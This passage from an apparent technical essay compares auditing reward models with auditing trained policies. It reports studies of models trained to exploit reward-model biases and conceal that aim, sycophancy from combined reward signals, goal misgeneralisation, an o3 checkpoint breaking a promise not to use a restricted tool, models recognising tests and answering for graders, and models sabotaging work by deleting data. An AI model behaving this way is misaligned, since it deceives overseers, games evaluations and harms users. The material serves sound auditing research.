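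A fixed test can mislead, as it did for a published correction for length bias. Huang and colleagues (2025) designed the correction to remove the correlation between length and reward. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average size of that correlation across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares replies to the same prompt, and within prompts, three of the four recent reward models had a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short replies. With one reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

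Developers can also test the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the possible outcomes of a correction by comparing replies from policies optimised before and after it, and measuring both the replies' true quality and the other features that the policy might exploit. They recommend using best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that they surveyed reported enough of this evidence. When they retested Fein and colleagues' edit, quality still improved with four of the five reward models, which is encouraging but doesn't show that every other feature stayed the same.

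Even the full test rules out substitution only among the features the developer measures. It also requires a measure of true quality, which is available for trivia questions but usually not for essays or advice.

A rubric can help with the list of features. Gaebler and colleagues aimed for broad coverage partly because changing the weight on one behaviour may shift behaviours that the rubric leaves out. Their rubric has a separate item for overstating certainty, so a developer who penalised length could watch that item and raise its penalty if confidence rose.

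### Repairing a directly trained policy

A developer who trained the policy directly can red-team it, collect better alternatives to its bad replies and continue training it with DPO on the new comparisons. This loop is shorter because the comparisons train the policy itself, and no separate reward model can push it back towards the mistake. Bias substitution can still occur. Lamparth and colleagues' analysis also covers implicit rewards, so a DPO policy that learns to write shorter replies may also become overconfident.

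If the developer has kept the reference policy, the implicit reward can help diagnose the failure. If the implicit reward ranks the bad reply last, as it did with "Sure." in the earlier laptop example, the policy has learned the right preference but not strongly enough, so the developer could try a smaller $\beta$. If it ranks the bad reply first, the developer needs new comparisons.

Editing a policy is riskier than editing a separate reward model. A policy's hidden representations determine both its replies and its implicit reward, so removing a direction from them may change the replies in unintended ways. A separate reward model only produces scores, which the developer can test after the edit and before training any policy on them.

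A developer can also get more training out of each correction with an explicit reward model, because the repaired model can score new replies to any number of prompts. With DPO, the developer needs a person, another model or the less reliable implicit reward to judge any further replies. Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that training through a reward model may also produce a better policy when replies are easier to judge than to write.

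The policy-only experiment in *ARES* doesn't show which repair works better, because it used reinforcement learning with the original reward model. A direct test would give both methods the same new comparisons. One method would retrain the reward model and then the policy, and the other would continue DPO. The test would also have to include the time spent retraining the reward model, which in *ARES* took two and a half of the repair's four hours on eight graphics processors.

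## What auditing the reward reveals about the trained policy

Repairing a reward is worth the effort only if its faults reach the policy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that did. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit seemed harmless at first, but it grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

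ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to use language playfully. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78$$

so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other replies.

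The instruction explained part of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared replies its models had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Unlike the pairs in a controlled audit, these replies differed in more than one word, so the signal may have rewarded a playful style that happened to include goblins. Either way, training on it would make goblins more common.

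OpenAI applied this reward signal only together with the Nerdy instruction, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction. One likely reason is that developers reuse a model's replies as examples in later training, so a habit rewarded in one setting appears in others. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

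Auditing the reward showed where the habit began, but would not alone have predicted how far it would spread. The audit also came only after users and employees noticed the creatures, because until then nobody had a reason to check the reward for them. An automated search might have found the problem earlier. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open reward model often favours replies with redundant spacing, which few people would think to test.

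OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy signal was a learned reward model. It could have been a language model grading replies from written instructions, which would make the episode weaker evidence about rewards learned from comparisons. A developer who had trained the policy directly could have run a similar check by counting how often the preferred reply in a recorded comparison mentions a goblin. But the recorded comparisons might include too few mentions of goblins for that count to be useful, whereas a reward signal can score any number of new replies.

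### Several reward signals at once

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

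Ratings of this kind can favour agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated people's conduct made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

Reward signals that are each reasonable can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 2 and a flattering one 1, while the feedback signal scores them 0 and 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. If its weight falls to 70%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin. Neither signal has changed, so auditing each one separately would give the same results before and after the change in weights, and the auditor has to test the weighted sum to detect the difference.

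OpenAI's tests of the policy also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

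### A model trained to exploit reward biases

OpenAI worked out both of these causes after the fact, with no known right answer to check against. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a known fault in a language model and asked other researchers to find it. They taught the model a set of invented reward-model biases and trained it to do whatever those biases favoured, and to conceal this aim. One invented bias was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

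In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases as if researchers had discovered them. Next, they had the model write several replies to each prompt, counted the biases each reply exploited, and used DPO to favour the two replies with the highest counts over the two with the lowest. (Marks and colleagues had used example replies and reinforcement learning for this step.) Finally, they used DPO again to train the model not to reveal what it was doing. This step matched one of the 52 biases, which was that reward models give very low scores to replies admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour.

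The researchers divided the other 51 biases into 46 for training and 5 for testing. The documents described all 51, but the researchers removed from the DPO data any example where a test bias applied or could have applied. After DPO, the model exploited the test biases more often too. It had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models instead of 46 separate habits. As further evidence, one feature of its hidden representations became active when it exploited biases as different as adding decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote.

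A model trained only to imitate the high-scoring replies did not generalise this way, and it used the test biases less than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have missed some examples where a test bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model to leave the bias out, but training on them with DPO would not, because DPO learns from the difference between two replies and neither reply in those pairs used the bias.

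This complicates the fifth premise. An auditor who knew everything that the DPO data rewarded would have found 46 habits but missed five others that the model had learned from other training text. Measuring a real reward model would not have helped either, because the biases were fictional. The policy's behaviour depended on false claims it had learned about reward models in general.

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent later solved the same auditing game in 13% of attempts, and in 42%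 when the system combined the findings of many agents. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and tools for interpreting the model's internal activations. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The training data included documents about what reward models supposedly favour, so the successful teams could learn about the policy's aim by reading about its reward. This supports the idea that information about the reward helps explain a policy. But developers of ordinary models would not have such documents and would have to measure their reward models' biases themselves.

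Questioning the model was much less useful. In the replication, questioning almost never produced a confession after the last stage of training, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Marks and colleagues had some success with two indirect methods. Having the model write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods essentially failed on the replicated model.

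*Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further and argues that outside reviewers cannot detect these faults from the model's replies alone, because the biases are fictional. That seems too strong for the individual habits, since anyone will notice chocolate in a recipe for sushi rice. But the replies do not show that the chocolate, the decimal places and the reminders to vote have a common cause.

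### Policies that pursue something else

A policy may fail to pursue the reward it was trained on, even if that reward has no faults. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

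Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Auditing the reward would reveal no fault, because the coin earns a reward of 10 wherever it is. The same could happen with the robot carrying the glass of water. If the laptop was always on the left of the table during training, the robot might learn to keep to the right, and then carry water over the laptop when someone moves the laptop there. The reward would still correctly penalise that path.

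As with inverse reinforcement learning, the data leave the answer open, because the training rewards fit several goals. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent's apparent goal with a probability for each possible reward function $R$, given a trajectory $\tau$ from the new environment:

$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the probability of $R$ before the auditor sees the trajectory. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same movements, so watching more of them doesn't change the odds. Suppose the agent then passes a coin in the middle of a level without taking it. If an agent heading for the end would do this 90% of the time and one seeking the coin only 5% of the time, the odds in favour of "reach the end" rise by a factor of 18. The auditor therefore needs situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

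Even in those situations, a simple success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running to the right often touches the coin by accident. The difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found a mismatch between an agent's learned scores and its policy. Their agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the value of each situation. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move in a direction, while the critic learned to value a location. The critic's scores were therefore an unreliable description of what the policy pursued, even though the agent learned both from the same experience.

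More varied training can fix the problem without changing the reward. When the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued the coin much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them throughout the level. A developer who has kept a correct reward function can reuse it to retrain the agent in more varied environments, though auditing the reward would not have revealed the need to retrain.

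### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can also follow its reward more closely than the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals reward-seeking, because graders usually reward what the developer wants.

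The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader $G$ rewards some feature $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers its opposite, written $\neg f$. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure as

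$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has the feature. A model that ignores both sets of documents has a gap of 0. So does one that merely becomes more likely to use any feature the documents mention.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run. A late version broke its promise in 87% of trials if the documents had said that the grader rewards completing the task, and in 9% if they had said that it rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The average gap across 14 coding tests also tended to grow during the run, although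 the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. None of these versions had received safety training, so the numbers do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

The measure also rose in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which is consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

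If a policy seeks reward, a fault in the reward is stronger evidence than the fifth premise requires. The policy might exploit the fault as soon as it learns about it, even if it was never rewarded for doing so, much as the replicated model exploited the five test biases. But the auditor would need to know what the policy has learned about its grader, and what it has learned may be wrong. The auditor also can't predict from the reward what the policy will do when nothing is grading it.

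Tests of the policy become less reliable too. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models, given a choice between a grader and a user, recognised it as a test and gave the answer they expected the testers to want. This is one reason the researchers conveyed the grader's preferences through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt. A separate reward model is probably less prone to this, since its training doesn't reward making a good impression on an auditor.

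### Comparing a policy with its base model

An auditor can look for traces of training in the policy itself. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a trained language model with the model it started from. The method uses logits, the numbers that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. For each token $v$ after a text $x$, it subtracts the base model's logit from the trained model's:

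$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{trained}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

With the settings that Kocher and colleagues recommend, the auditor runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in every text, lists the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most. This produces 30,000 lists, and the result is the set of tokens that appear in most of them. The method works because training changes a model's logits even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit in a text about football.

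For any one text, $\Delta^v(x)$ differs from $\log(p_{\text{trained}}/p_{\text{base}})$ by the same amount for every token. Diff Mining therefore ranks tokens by the same log-ratio as DPO's implicit reward, with the base model as the reference policy. An auditor can compute this log-ratio no matter how the developer trained the policy, but it reflects everything the model has learned since the base version, not just people's preferences.

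Kocher and colleagues applied the method to the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to exploit and conceal reward biases. Without asking it any questions, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate", "decimal", "population" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The most frequent tokens were versions of "AI", a hint at the common theme. Words for colours also appeared when they used Spanish or multilingual texts. Inspecting the policy thus gave a clue to one of the five test biases, a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish replies, even though the DPO data never rewarded it.

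They also compared Diff Mining with an earlier method, Activation Difference Lens, which compares the two models' internal activations. They diluted the special training data with up to twice as much ordinary text to make its traces harder to find. Diff Mining returned more relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an AI agent given those tokens guessed the subject of the training more accurately.

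The tokens are clues that an auditor still has to interpret. "Aluminum" and "copper" came from a bias towards giving the atomic numbers of chemical elements, but an auditor without the list of biases might conclude that the model had read about chemistry. Nor could an auditor tell from "JavaScript" that the model avoids semicolons when it writes in that language. The goblins would probably have been easy to find, but a fault such as sycophancy may have no characteristic word.

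It is also unclear how far the method detected the habits themselves rather than the vocabulary of the synthetic documents. The model had read thousands of words about chocolate and Kotlin in those documents, which alone could have raised these logits. In another model trained on documents, a variant of the method returned a group of capitalised word fragments that came from the documents' headings. A policy that learned its habits only from rewards would not have been trained on such documents.

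*AuditBench* gives a reason to take this doubt seriously. It trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing. Some models learned the behaviour from documents and others from example conversations. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

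That tool raised success above 80% for the models trained on documents. The advantage largely disappeared for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Tools for reading internal activations helped with some of the document-trained models but made little difference on those trained on conversations. *AuditBench* did not include Diff Mining, but its results suggest that a method's success on a document-trained model may overstate how well it would work on an ordinary policy.

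Reading a model's activations may not add much to reading its replies. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, AI predictors judged whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Predictors that could also examine the model's activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript. Observing behaviour can work well if the model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In another Anthropic test, a human auditor and an AI agent examined five models, three of which sabotaged work inside the company by deleting data or breaking code. They identified all three and raised no false alarm about the other two.

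### Which faults each audit can catch

An audit of the reward and an audit of the policy can each find faults that the other misses.

| Fault | Auditing the reward | Auditing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours a habit, and the policy has learned it | Finds it if someone tests for the habit | Finds it if the habit is frequent or someone tests for it |
| The reward overrates a reply that the policy almost never gives | Can find it | Usually misses it |
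| Several signals combine badly | Finds it only by testing the weighted sum | Finds it if a test measures the resulting behaviour |
| The reward is correct, but the policy pursues another goal | Misses it | Finds it where the two goals lead to different behaviour |
| A habit spreads beyond the setting that rewarded it | Finds only the origin | Can find it |
| The policy acts on false information about its grader | Misses it | May find clues, especially with the training data |

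The overrated reply matters most to a developer who wants to reuse the reward. In McKinney and colleagues' grid, for example, a developer could not have found the wrongly rewarded cell by watching the first policy.

When a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, only its behaviour in new situations can reveal the fault. This limits the fifth premise. A fault in the reward gives the developer a reason to look for matching behaviour in the policy, and in the goblin case the match was close. But finding no fault in the reward doesn't show that the policy is sound, because the policy may have learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward or picked up a habit somewhere else.
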